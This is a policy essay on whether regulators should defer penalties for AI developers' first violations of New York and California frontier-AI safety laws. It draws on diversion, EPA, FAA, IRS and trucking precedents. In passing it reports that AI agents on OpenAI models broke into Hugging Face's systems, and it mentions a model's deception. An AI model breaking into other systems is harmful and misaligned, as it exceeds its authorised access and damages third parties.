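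The same paper, however, mentions several studies which found that penalties for driving offences, including drunk driving, make offenders less likely to reoffend. Agan and colleagues note that driving violations don't generally create a criminal record. Leniency may therefore help when a penalty comes with a damaging record but increase reoffending when it doesn't, and a company facing a civil penalty under the RAISE Act seems closer to the second case.

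### Whether an AI developer has a comparable stigma to lose

A criminal record hurts a job applicant partly because the employer knows little else about him. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel cite a finding that applicants with felony convictions are 63% less likely to get a callback. There are only a few large frontier developers, though, and their customers, investors and recruits can read about their models and mishaps in the news.

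Government buyers could probably do a developer the most harm, because losing public contracts might cost it far more than a $1 million penalty. The American Law Institute, whose proposals are not mainly about corporate crime, notes that prosecutors already make agreements with companies to spare them severe consequences such as losing a licence. But a dismissal would not remove the risk of losing contracts, because US federal agencies can exclude a supplier for serious misconduct that never led to a conviction.

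The other candidates look weaker. An insurer would want to know about the incident itself, whatever the attorney general did about it. Investors would hardly notice a $1 million penalty, though they might well care if the incident delayed a product or led to lawsuits. Some safety researchers might refuse to join a company with a violation on its record, but they would probably hear about the incident anyway from people who worked there.

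The stigma is therefore likely to be small unless a legislature attaches legal consequences to a first violation. New York arguably does, since a first violation can raise the cap on the penalty for each later one by $2 million. That increase is still minor for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The stigma argument is stronger for a developer that has just crossed that revenue threshold and sells mostly to hospitals or public agencies, whose purchasing rules might count any safety finding against a bidder.

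The reasons for reoffending differ too. Many of the Harris County defendants had poor prospects of lawful employment, which diversion improved. Competition is a more plausible reason for a frontier developer to cut corners on safety, and clearing the company's record does nothing to reduce it. How companies have behaved after deferrals is better evidence than any analogy with the Harris County defendants.

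In Microeconomic Insights' *Second chance*, the economists also acknowledge two limits that matter more for AI than for shoplifting. They could not test whether leniency encourages other people to offend, although they expect any such effect to be smaller than the benefit. A handful of developers with large legal departments would learn about one another's deferrals much faster than Houston's first-time defendants would. The study is also poorly suited to measuring rare but very harmful events, such as a murder by someone who was diverted. Legislators wrote the frontier AI laws largely to address such events, so a good average result would be less reassuring for AI.

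### First violations by businesses in France and China

France and China already forgive some first violations by businesses, and neither requires a term of good behaviour first.

The French parliament created a "right to make mistakes" in 2018. A speaker in an Assemblée nationale committee summed up the philosophy with the saying that to err is human, but to persist is diabolical. The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi pour un État au service d'une société de confiance* (2018), bars officials from fining a person or business for breaking a rule for the first time if the offender corrects the violation, either unprompted or by a deadline the officials set. Anyone who acted fraudulently or in bad faith loses the protection, but officials have to prove it.

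The exclusions would cover most of what a frontier developer might do wrong. The right does not apply to rules that directly protect public health, safety or the environment, to penalties that EU law requires, or to penalties that regulators impose on the professionals they supervise. The government's explanatory memorandum, which the Assemblée nationale published, justifies the last exclusion only by the regulators' "specificities". In any case, the European Commission fines providers of general-purpose AI models, and a French law governing French officials doesn't bind it.

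Some of the law's tax provisions also limit how far back officials look for an earlier violation. One waives the fine for a first infraction in the current calendar year and the three before it, and another, on indirect taxes, sets a six-year limit. An old violation eventually stops counting without anyone having to erase it. The RAISE Act has no such limit, and adding one would give a developer part of the benefit of a cleared record.

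China's rule covers more kinds of violations, but usually smaller ones. Article 33 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (China Daily, 2021) requires officials to waive the penalty for a minor violation that the offender corrects promptly and that harms nobody. Officials may also waive it for a first violation that causes slight harm, if the offender corrects it promptly. Rules published by the Shanghai Municipal Government (2026) seem to count first violations separately for each type of illegal act, so a company could have several.

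The beneficiaries are usually small businesses. Shine's *New impunity rules give minor offenders second chance* describes a Shanghai shop whose staff washed a car on the street on a busy day. The shop could have been fined up to 3,000 yuan (about $441), but inspectors let it off when they returned and found that it had fixed the problem. The Guangzhou Administration for Market Regulation lets a franchisor off only if it refunds its franchisees, obtains their forgiveness and meets one of several tests of size, such as having charged no more than 100,000 yuan in total.

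Similar leniency has applied under China's Cybersecurity Law since January 1, 2026. A new Article 73 adopts the penalty law's grounds for reducing or waiving a punishment, which Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* calls a "safe harbor mechanism". The same amendment added an article on the safe development of AI, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). An AI developer could therefore ask for leniency over a small first breach of that law. But the amendment also introduced fines for some failures that had previously led only to warnings and orders to correct them, according to the law firm CMS.

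Neither country's rule seems to have a published evaluation. The rules show that governments will forgive small first violations by businesses, but not that the businesses behave better afterwards. Both rules also depend on officials knowing whether a violation is the first, which is hard if they have deleted the record of an earlier one.

### Would companies report more?

Companies might report problems more readily if reporting didn't leave a permanent record. The law firm Fangda Partners makes a similar argument about China's new cybersecurity provisions, suggesting that leniency lowers the risk for a company that reports a small data breach. China's penalty law also offers a lighter penalty to offenders who confess to a violation that officials did not know about. The cybersecurity provisions are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether companies are reporting more.

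A developer that reports a critical safety incident on time usually needs no deferral, because the state laws don't penalise the incident itself. This responds to the obvious objection that it seems odd to reward a company for obeying the law, since large frontier developers already have to report such incidents.

That reply is weaker once a developer has missed the deadline. Suppose the company in the March 2027 example realises that its report is late, and nobody outside the company knows about the incident. It expects to pay $1 million if it reports now. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it expects to pay $4 million, for a first violation and a later one. It puts the chance of discovery at 10%.

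Suppose a company has missed the deadline for reporting a violation. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being discovered and losing $4 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $400,000, less than half the cost of reporting late. If a deferral replaced the penalty with conditions that cost the company $200,000, reporting would be cheaper. These figures are invented, but a penalty for lateness gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason not to report at all. Better detection would also solve the problem, because at a 30% chance of discovery, silence would cost $1.2 million on average, and the company would do better to report even without a deferral.

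An on-time report can also reveal a violation, for instance by showing that the developer ignored its own safety framework. The developer is the first to judge whether a harmless deception by one of its models counts as a critical safety incident. If its lawyers expect a report to put a permanent violation on its record, they have a reason to decide that the deception doesn't count.

This argument supports leniency for companies that come forward, but not for a company that the state caught by itself. It only partly supports clearing the record, since the saving in the example comes from dropping the penalty. Clearing the record would give a company more reason to come forward if it feared publicity or New York's higher cap more than the first fine, which it might with fines this small. But the same fear gives every developer a reason to avoid violations, and a promise to clear the record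 would weaken that reason.

A company also needs to know in advance what it will get for reporting. If an attorney general decided each case only after the report arrived, a cautious legal department would have little reason to send it. A French business that meets the conditions can rely on forgiveness because officials must grant it. In China, officials can decide whether to forgive a first violation that caused slight harm. The American Law Institute wants prosecutors to publish their criteria for deferral.

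## The case for deferring the penalty but keeping the record

A regulator could also waive the first penalty but keep the record of the breach. Supporters think leniency works because, with the breach on record, the company loses its good standing and has to behave well to get it back. The argument comes mostly from economists who study pollution control, where inspectors have often let first violators off.

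In standard economic theory, a firm obeys a rule only if obeying costs less than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) seldom inspected or fined polluters in the 1980s, yet most of them seemed to comply most of the time. The case for deferring the penalty but keeping the record began with an explanation that the economist Winston Harrington proposed in 1988.

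### How Harrington's model works

Harrington assumed that the law caps the fine, so the regulator can't make every firm comply just by raising it. Instead, the regulator sorts firms into two groups, those in good standing and those being watched. Inspectors rarely visit firms in good standing, and if they find a violation at one, they move the firm to the watched group without fining it. They visit watched firms more often and fine the violators. A watched firm that passes an inspection can return to good standing.

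Suppose that:

- complying costs a company $2 million a year;
- the fine is $3 million, the same as New York's cap for a later violation;
- inspectors have a 0.1 chance of visiting a company in good standing each year, and a 0.5 chance of visiting a watched one;
- inspections are always accurate, and one clean inspection restores good standing;
- the company treats a dollar next year as worth 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9).

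If the regulator kept no groups and inspected everyone at the higher rate, the expected fine would be $1.5 million a year. Complying costs $2 million, so the company would violate every year.

With two groups, the company also has to consider where it will be next year. Take a company that violates while in good standing and complies while watched, and let D be the total extra cost of starting out watched. The watched company pays $2 million this year that it would otherwise have saved. It then has a 0.5 chance of still being in the watched group next year, compared with a 0.1 chance if it had started in good standing. In millions of dollars:

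D = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) × D

D = 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 3.125

Being watched therefore costs the company about $3.1 million more than being in good standing. A watched company that complies pays $0.5 million more than the expected fine, but it gets a 0.5 chance of returning to good standing, worth about $1.4 million today (0.9 × 0.5 × 3.125), so it complies. The general formula in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) implies that it would keep complying until compliance cost about $5.05 million a year, more than three times the expected fine.

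A company in good standing, by contrast, violates the rule, because doing so saves it $2 million and brings only a 0.1 chance of joining the watched group, which costs it about $0.28 million. On average it violates for ten years, complies for two years under watch, and then goes back to violating. It breaks the rule about 83% of the time and never pays a fine.

The threat in this model depends on the record. If the regulator kept no record, it would treat every breach as the first, and the company would never comply. But a company in this model has no good reason to avoid its first breach. Friesen points out that sorting firms has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because a firm that always complies never has to worry about the watched group. To deter the first breach in this example, the regulator would have to impose the full $3 million fine for it and inspect every company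 in at least two years out of three.

### How long the regulator has to remember

Harrington's model gives only limited support for a lasting record. In the model, one clean inspection fully restores the company's standing, much as the end of an ACD does for a defendant, so the regulator needs to remember the breach only until then. The chance to regain that standing also gives the company a reason to comply. If inspectors watched it forever at the same rate, it would start violating again, because the $2 million gain would exceed the expected fine of $1.5 million.

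Friesen found that a regulator needs fewer inspections if it picks firms for closer watching at random rather than by their record of past breaches, as long as they can leave the watched group only by passing an inspection. This scheme stops working when compliance is very expensive or the regulator wants a high rate of it, and a company with a clean history would surely complain about being picked. Still, it suggests that close watching and having to pass an inspection to escape it do more to produce compliance than a record of the original breach.

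The economist Joseph Greenberg's 1984 model offers stronger support for keeping violations on record for a long time. It adds a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, note that this can reduce violations dramatically. But they also note a serious flaw. If inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. Even if only one inspection in 50 were wrong, a compliant firm inspected every quarter would more likely than not be falsely accused within nine years.

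All of these models simplify a good deal. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. Frontier developers differ a lot, and New York's attorney general would have trouble working out what a safety commitment costs any of them. The models also assume regular inspections, whereas the RAISE Act depends mostly on companies' own reports. A company that could escape its record by changing its name would also have no reason to earn back its good standing.

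Heyes and Rickman offer a rival explanation for the original puzzle in *Regulatory dealing*. They suggest that an agency may tolerate violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others. An agency could make such a bargain without treating past offenders any differently.

### Tests in the laboratory and on air pollution

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, who played the part of firms for small amounts of real money. In the version most like the example above, complying cost 200 experimental dollars and the expected fine in the watched group was 150. A student in the watched group who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of leaving it.

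Students responded to being watched and to the prospect of release, but less sharply than the model predicted. They violated 89% of the time in good standing and 37% of the time while watched, whereas the model predicted that they would always violate in good standing and never while watched. When the researchers cut the chance of release to 10%, the violation rate in the watched group rose to 49%.

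Cason and Gangadharan also describe an earlier tax experiment that may be more useful for AI. When auditors who caught someone cheating then checked that person's future returns, people cheated until they were audited and reported honestly for the next two rounds. People complied more when auditors checked past returns instead, because they could no longer change those.

Inspectors usually can't check last year's emissions, so reviewing past compliance is seldom practical for pollution. A developer's logs might make it practical for AI. If New York's attorney general found that a company had filed an incident report late, the office could agree to defer the penalty on the condition that the company share the previous two years of its incident log. A company in good standing would then have a reason to comply even before its first detected breach, a reason that Harrington's model doesn't provide.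 But the company would have to keep the logs, and it might be tempted to keep fewer of them.

The best field evidence comes from the EPA's enforcement of the Clean Air Act. The agency designates some plants, including repeat offenders, as high priority violators, then inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in a working paper, give the example of a large Texas oil refinery. In 2011, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the refinery leaked benzene and other pollutants. The leak made it a high priority violator. The next year it had a smaller release and was fined twice as much as it had been for similar releases before the leak. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and lost its high priority status in 2013.

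In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used seven years of data on American industrial plants to estimate how burdensome fines, inspections and high priority violator status are to plants. They estimated that the status is as burdensome as a $10,900 fine every quarter. They then simulated what would happen if the EPA stopped raising fines for high priority violators. In the published version, pollution damage rises by 164% if total fines stay the same. To hold pollution steady, the agency would have to raise fines by 519%.

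These effects are large, though they come from a simulation, not an actual policy change. They are good evidence for treating a company more severely after a breach. They are weaker evidence for waiving the first penalty, because the EPA can also fine ordinary violators, and for keeping a permanent record, because plants can leave the list by fixing their problems.

### Raising the price of the second breach

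A record can discourage even a first breach if it raises the penalty for later ones. *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) presents a model in which people have two opportunities to offend. Someone considering a first offence knows that getting caught would bring a sanction now and a higher one for any second offence.

New York's caps show how this might apply to a developer. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that the state will catch it in another violation. If the first violation still counts, it adds up to $2 million to the maximum penalty for the second, or $1 million on average. That is as much as the first penalty, so a deferral that kept the record could preserve about half of the total deterrent. If the attorney general agreed not to count the first violation, no deterrent would remain. But the record deters only companies that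 expect to get caught again, so a company planning a single, very profitable breach could ignore it.

Economists don't agree that penalties should always rise with repeat offences. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, analysed four cases that differ in what offenders gain. In one case it may be best to fine repeat offenders more, in another it may be best to fine them less, and in the other two the best fine doesn't change. Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, described the existing results as mixed or qualified, and made a case for harsher later penalties when offenders learn to evade detection. Such learning seems a realistic worry for AI, since a developer that has been through one investigation knows which logs the state asks for.

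A lenient first response can also save a regulator's money for the cases that matter. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) examines why Norway's pollution authority usually sent violators a warning letter and prosecuted only those who still failed to comply. The paper uses an example with 1,000 firms, each of which would spend $20,000 to comply, and a regulator with $100,000 for prosecutions. Each dollar the regulator spends on a case produces a two-dollar penalty.

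With ten violators, the regulator can spend $10,000 on each and win penalties of $20,000, just enough to make compliance worthwhile. With more than ten, the penalties fall below the cost of complying, and every firm decides to violate in the next period. If each firm has a 0.8% chance of violating by accident, as Nyborg and Telle assumed, the regulator has an 18% chance of losing control in any period. If it warns violators first, it has to prosecute only the firms that violate twice, and the risk falls almost to zero.

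Nyborg and Telle's argument supports a second chance but not a lasting record, since firms in their model get a new warning every period. It also assumes that the regulator inspects every firm every time. They acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main problem, as it probably is for frontier AI. A few developers are unlikely to overwhelm an attorney general with cases, although one well-funded defendant could take up a lot of a small team's time.

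Evidence from real warnings is scarce. The legal scholar Delcianna Winders found that published data on the effectiveness of warnings was "virtually non-existent", according to the article abstract in Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?*

### Forgiving the penalty in aviation, pollution and tax

Several US agencies already waive penalties and keep a record of the waiver. Each of the three schemes below limits how soon someone can get leniency again, though none involves a formal period of good behaviour.

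| Scheme | What the agency waives | What it keeps | How long this blocks further leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting Program | A civil penalty or licence suspension | Any finding of a violation | 5 years |
| EPA Audit Policy | All or 75% of the punitive part of a penalty | The settlement, which is public | 3 years at the same site, or 5 for a pattern across a company's sites |
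| IRS first-time abatement | Penalties for filing, paying or depositing tax late | A record of the waiver | 3 tax years |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its programme in 1975 to learn about safety problems that people might otherwise hide. Pilots, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents.

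If a pilot accidentally flies into restricted airspace and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still hear about it from air traffic control. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can then make a finding that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension. The pilot must not have had another such finding in the previous five years, and the waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence. DOM Magazine's *Changes To The Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities For Mechanics* warns that the finding still goes into the person's FAA file.

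The programme separates learning from discipline. NASA keeps an account of what happened without the pilot's name, while the FAA records its finding but doesn't punish the pilot. The FAA believes that people who report have a "constructive attitude" that tends to prevent future violations, but its circular offers no figures to support this. The programme covers only accidental violations, so under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose lawyers knowingly held back an incident report wouldn't qualify.

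The FAA has a separate programme for companies such as airlines. If a company promptly discloses a violation and meets the other conditions, FAA guidance provides for a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty. The agency then treats the case as closed unless the company fails to finish the repairs it agreed to. This is similar to an adjournment in contemplation of dismissal (ACD), except that unfinished repairs, rather than a new offence, reopen the case.

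The EPA's scheme is the most relevant to AI developers because it deals with companies and their paperwork. The agency divides a penalty into the money a company gained by breaking the rules and a punitive part based on how serious the violation was. Under *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the agency waives the whole punitive part if the company found the violation through an audit or a compliance system, disclosed it within 21 days, corrected it and met several other conditions. If the company found the violation some other way but met the remaining conditions, the agency reduces the punitive part by 75%.

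The EPA can still collect whatever the company gained, so that violators don't undercut competitors who obeyed the law. A deferral for an AI developer could do the same in principle. But if a company skipped a safety test promised in its framework and released a model two months early, the extra sales could far exceed New York's $1 million cap, and the attorney general could recover very little of that gain as a penalty.

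The EPA counts a forgiven violation against the company. It refuses further leniency for the same or a closely related violation at the same site for three years, or five if there is a pattern across the company's sites. It reasons that the company has already had "clear notice of its noncompliance and an opportunity to correct the problem". The three years run from the notice, not from the violation. Under a similar rule, the developer that filed a late report in March 2027 and soon received a notice couldn't get another deferral for a late report in 2029, but it could in 2031.

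Some violations don't qualify even the first time. The EPA excludes those that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger, though by 2000 it had never refused a company on those grounds. It also won't forgive a breach of an earlier settlement, because companies would otherwise have little reason to keep their promises. The same reasoning applies to a developer that breaks the conditions of its deferral.

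The agency publishes its settlements and opposes state laws that keep companies' environmental audits secret. That publicity doesn't seem to have deterred many companies. About 670 organisations had used the policy by October 1999, and EPA (2021) counted more than 10,000 organisations between 1995 and 2020, at nearly 28,000 facilities. More than half of the violations they disclosed were failures to report under a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about hazardous chemicals. Those violations are fairly similar to filing an AI incident report late.

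These numbers weaken the argument that companies will come forward only if the state clears their records. They don't show that the policy made companies comply better. In an early survey, 88% of users said they would use the policy again, but we would expect companies to like a policy that cut their penalties. Polluters also had more reason to fear discovery than AI developers do now, since the EPA had inspectors who might have found the violations anyway.

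The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a simpler rule, called first-time abatement. It can waive penalties for filing a return late, paying late or, for employers, depositing payroll taxes late. The taxpayer must have filed the required returns and had no penalties in the previous three tax years, other than any the IRS removed for a good reason. A penalty waived under first-time abatement still counts, so someone who gets one waiver has to wait before getting another. The tax itself is still due. The rule is easy to apply because the IRS can look up the taxpayer's history, which it couldn't do if it deleted the record of each waiver.

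### When nobody has proved the first breach

Keeping a record is harder to justify if nobody ever proved the accusation. A company with a good defence, such as a genuine dispute over when its 72 hours began, might still have accepted a deferral to avoid a lawsuit.

The aviation programme largely avoids this problem, because only a finding of a violation counts against a pilot. The EPA also counts formal complaints and notices of violation, which are only allegations, and any earlier reduction in a penalty. But the company loses only its chance of further leniency, and it seems reasonable to refuse leniency a second time on weaker evidence than a court would need to impose a fine. It also seems reasonable to monitor the company more closely on such evidence, since inspectors don't normally need to prove one violation before they look for another.

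Tripling the maximum penalty is much more serious. New York's attorney general should at least have to prove the 2027 violation in the 2029 case, where the company could contest it. That would only be possible if someone had kept the logs and the timeline from 2027. The company might also want these records, since they could show that its report was on time.

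## The case for penalising the first serious breach

Opponents of deferral argue that a first breach can be too dangerous to forgive. A regulator that waives the penalty for a company's first serious breach relies on being able to punish the next one, but the first could itself cause a catastrophe. The most careful arguments for penalising first offences come from economics, criminal law and road safety, and few of them were written with AI developers in mind.

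### What a free first breach does to deterrence

In the standard economic model, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey in *law, public enforcement of*, a penalty deters a breach only if:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, and would earn an extra $5 million by skipping the test and releasing a model early. If the state has a 25% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter the company. New York caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

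In the same model, the ideal fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. Suppose skipping the test creates a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, which is roughly the threshold for catastrophic damage in the state laws. The expected harm is $10 million, so with a 25% chance of detection, the fine should be $40 million.

The state could instead wait and fine only the companies whose models cause disasters. The fine would then have to be about $1 billion, which a developer with $500 million in revenue probably couldn't pay. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. Penalising the company for using the tank takes a smaller fine than waiting to see if the tank ruptures, which helps when the company couldn't pay for a spill. By the same logic, a regulator worried about AI catastrophes should penalise the skipped test even if nothing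 went wrong.

A deferral would undo this. If the fine is $40 million and the state always learns of a disaster, a company that skips the test expects to pay about $10.3 million, so it runs the test. If the state instead defers the fine for any first breach that turns out to be harmless, the company pays the fine only if the disaster happens. Its expected cost drops to $400,000 plus the cost of any conditions, so it skips the test to earn the $5 million. Lawsuits by victims would restore some of the deterrent, but only up to what the company could pay.

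The real chance of detection may be well below 25%. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California risks enforcing its law only in "fairly egregious cases".

Settling a first case weakens deterrence too, because a company settles only if it expects to do better than it would at trial. Settlements also deprive courts of the chance to develop the law. That loss would be serious for the RAISE Act, which doesn't define "violation". If New York's attorney general deferred the first few cases, nobody would learn how a court interprets the word.

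Polinsky and Shavell would offer a discount to companies that come forward. In the earlier example of a missed deadline, the expected cost of staying silent was $400,000. A penalty of $390,000 would make reporting cheaper while preserving nearly all of the deterrent. But the state would need a good estimate of its chances of detecting a violation. If the company thought the chance was 5% rather than 10%, it would expect silence to cost only $200,000 and would keep quiet.

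### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The most direct recent call for punishing AI developers came after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The legal researcher Darryl Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new corporate crime. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

- an AI system did something that caused harm above a threshold set by statute;
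- the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it only inside the company.

The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the AI system or any employee intended anything.

Slabe's model is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The company has to prove this because it holds the evidence. A trial over an AI incident would therefore be mostly about the company's safeguards.

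There are other ways to make a company criminally responsible for its AI systems. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would attribute an AI system's conduct to the firm that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that this rule ignores how good the firm's precautions were. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests borrowing an Australian approach called Systems Intentionality, which infers a company's state of mind from its policies and practices.

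Slabe doesn't discuss deferral, but his argument for criminal liability is relevant to it. Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI, and the two companies worked together to repair the damage. That was sensible for Hugging Face, but Slabe argues that damages "only move money between two parties" and don't mark the conduct as wrong. A conviction publicly condemns the company. The court can then also order it to withdraw a model, or put it on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision.

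A civil penalty falls somewhere in between. It goes to the state and normally follows a finding that the company broke the law, so it expresses some disapproval. A deferral modelled on an ACD would remove that finding as well as the penalty.

The proposal is a limited argument against deferral. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. A failure-to-prevent offence is also compatible with leniency, since British prosecutors have used deferred prosecution agreements for the older offence of failing to prevent bribery. And because the crime requires harm, it wouldn't cover a skipped test that happened to cause none, which is the breach that the economic argument gives most reason to penalise.

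### Why truck drivers can't defer a traffic case

American law already excludes one group of people from deferral because of the danger they pose. In New York, section 170.55, as published by FindLaw, bars an adjournment in contemplation of dismissal (ACD) for any traffic offence other than parking if the defendant holds a commercial licence or learner's permit, or was driving a commercial vehicle. A truck driver charged with reckless driving therefore can't get an ACD, even if he was driving his own car, though he could get one for stealing a jacket.

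Such exclusions stem from a federal rule. Under section 384.226 of the eCFR's *Minimum Standards for Substantial Compliance by States*, a state may not hide a commercial driver's traffic conviction, defer judgment or allow diversion if that would keep the conviction off a national driver record. The rule exempts parking, vehicle weight and vehicle defect violations. According to *Commercial Motor Vehicles and Masking* (Denning, 2019), states that ignore the federal licensing standards can lose up to 4% of their federal highway funds after the first year and up to 8% in later years.

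Lawyers call the forbidden practice masking. The National Traffic Law Center's *Masking Quick Reference Guide* gives the example of a court that accepts a no-contest plea to reckless driving, adjourns the case for six months and then dismisses it because the driver has stayed out of trouble. The guide states that "an adjournment pending dismissal is prohibited".

Before 1986, a trucker could escape his driving history by holding licences in several states, because those states didn't share his record. Congress then introduced one licence and one record for each driver, and in 1999 it banned masking. *Mastering Masking* (Earleywine, 2019), an article by an attorney at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), explains that commercial drivers are professionals whose vehicles can do far more damage than a car. In fatal crashes involving large trucks and buses, more than 80% of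 the dead were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles.

The record of a first offence also determines the penalty for a second. A first major offence, such as driving a truck drunk, disqualifies the driver for at least a year, or three if he was carrying hazardous materials. A second disqualifies him for life, though some drivers can be reinstated after ten years. If a court hid the first offence, the second would be treated as a first, and the driver could be back on the road in a year.

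An Indiana driver named Hargrave tried to get around the ban on diversion for commercial drivers. After prosecutors charged him with drunk driving, he surrendered his commercial licence and obtained diversion. An appellate court ruled that he was ineligible because he had held the licence at the time of the offence. If the court had allowed the diversion, he could have avoided a conviction and later returned to professional driving with a clean record. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from qualifying for a deferral by withdrawing the model after the incident.

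Like truck drivers, frontier developers do skilled work that endangers mostly other people, and they know that the law expects more of them than of the general public. A developer's mistake could also do much more damage than a driver's.

The biggest difference between truckers and AI developers is that a developer doesn't need a licence to train a frontier model. A trucker's first major offence takes him off the road, whereas a developer's first violation costs it at most $1 million in New York and doesn't stop it from operating. The driver record also helps officials and employers keep track of a huge number of people they have never met, while regulators already know who the large frontier developers are.

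The federal rule is also a better precedent for keeping a record than for insisting on a penalty. It defines a conviction to include cases where the court suspends the penalty, so a court could excuse a driver's fine as long as the conviction went on his record, though he would still be disqualified for a major offence. Prosecutors can also drop a case for lack of evidence. New York's exclusion is stricter because it rules out an ACD altogether.

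It is unclear how much the ban on masking has improved safety. FMCSA's *Commercial Driver's License Standards, Requirements and Penalties* (2002) estimated that the ban would cost $16.3 million over ten years, and that the whole package of changes would break even if it prevented 700 truck crashes a year, about 0.15% of the total. The 700 figure does not measure the changes' actual effect. The rate of fatal crashes involving large trucks and buses roughly halved between 1985 and 2017, but the ban came midway through that period, along with many other changes.

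### How much a $1 million penalty is worth

Supporters of deferral have a good reply to the economic argument. The American penalties are too small to deter much, so deferring them would give up almost nothing. A $1 million penalty is about 18 hours of revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and less than an hour for one with $10 billion. In the example of the skipped test, the company would gain $5 million by breaking its promise, so a $1 million penalty wouldn't stop it even if the state were certain to find out.

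This reply depends on the penalties staying small. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and they could raise it again. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* points out that an attorney general could count each missed requirement, or each model that broke the rules, as a separate violation. In the European Union, where the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, waiving a first fine could give up a serious deterrent.

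Supporters also argue that a deferral protects the public sooner. A New York court can attach an order of protection to an ACD without waiting for a trial. Similarly, a developer could agree within weeks to stop offering a model to the public, or to restrict what it can do, until outside experts had tested its safeguards. A contested lawsuit could take years, and the company might have replaced the model several times by then.

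But a penalty too small to deter a company is usually too small to make it accept expensive conditions, so each reply weakens the other. Deployment limits are a realistic condition only if the company fears something worse, such as a large European fine, a damaging public trial or a court order.

A regulator can also act quickly without forgiving the violation. FMCSA can disqualify a driver whose continued driving would pose an imminent hazard, and a court can still convict him later. For AI, *Simple summary of AI safety laws* suggests that attorneys general can often get court orders against companies even when a statute doesn't mention such orders. But the attorney general would have to persuade a judge, while a company that has agreed to a deferral has already accepted its terms.

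### Which breaches should qualify

The two sides might still agree to defer penalties for some breaches and not others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour much like the Environmental Protection Agency's policy for polluters, which would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. Under the frontier AI laws, a similar line might look like this:

| First breach | Eligible for deferral? | Why |
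|---|---|---|
| Missing or late paperwork | Yes, once corrected | It creates little danger by itself |
| Late incident report | Usually, if the company came forward | A penalty could discourage reporting |
| Late report of an imminent danger | No | The delay could cost lives |
| Skipping a promised safeguard | Only if the added risk was small | The company gambled with other people's safety |
| Knowingly false statement | No | The state relies on what companies tell it |
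| Serious harm caused by a breach | No | The public would expect a finding of fault |

Late reports are the hardest cases to decide. Slabe thinks regulators could reasonably penalise a missed deadline without proving fault, while supporters of deferral worry that companies that have missed it would then not report at all. One way to divide these cases is by which deadline the company missed. California normally allows 15 days, but Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that a company has only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to public health or safety. A company that misses the shorter deadline has a much weaker claim to leniency.

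The case for excluding false statements from deferral is stronger. Polinsky and Shavell explain that more harmful acts should carry heavier sanctions, so that people who break the law still have a reason to limit the damage. If the state deferred penalties for both late reports and false ones, a company that had missed its deadline would have less to lose by misreporting when its engineers discovered the problem.

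Denying deferral only when a violation causes actual harm would be an easy rule to apply, but it would reward luck. Two developers might skip the same test, and only one of their models might hurt someone. If the lucky developer got a deferral, the next company would again have little reason to run the test. Eligibility should therefore depend mainly on the risk that the company knew or should have known it was taking. That is harder to judge than harm, and companies would argue about it.

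Small breaches may also predict serious ones. The National District Attorneys Association's *Masking in Indiana* (2022) reports that seemingly minor infractions, such as failing to signal, are among the best predictors of a commercial driver's future crash. Nobody has enough data to say whether late paperwork predicts more serious failures at AI companies. If it does, the state could still defer the penalty, but it would have reason to keep a record of the breach.

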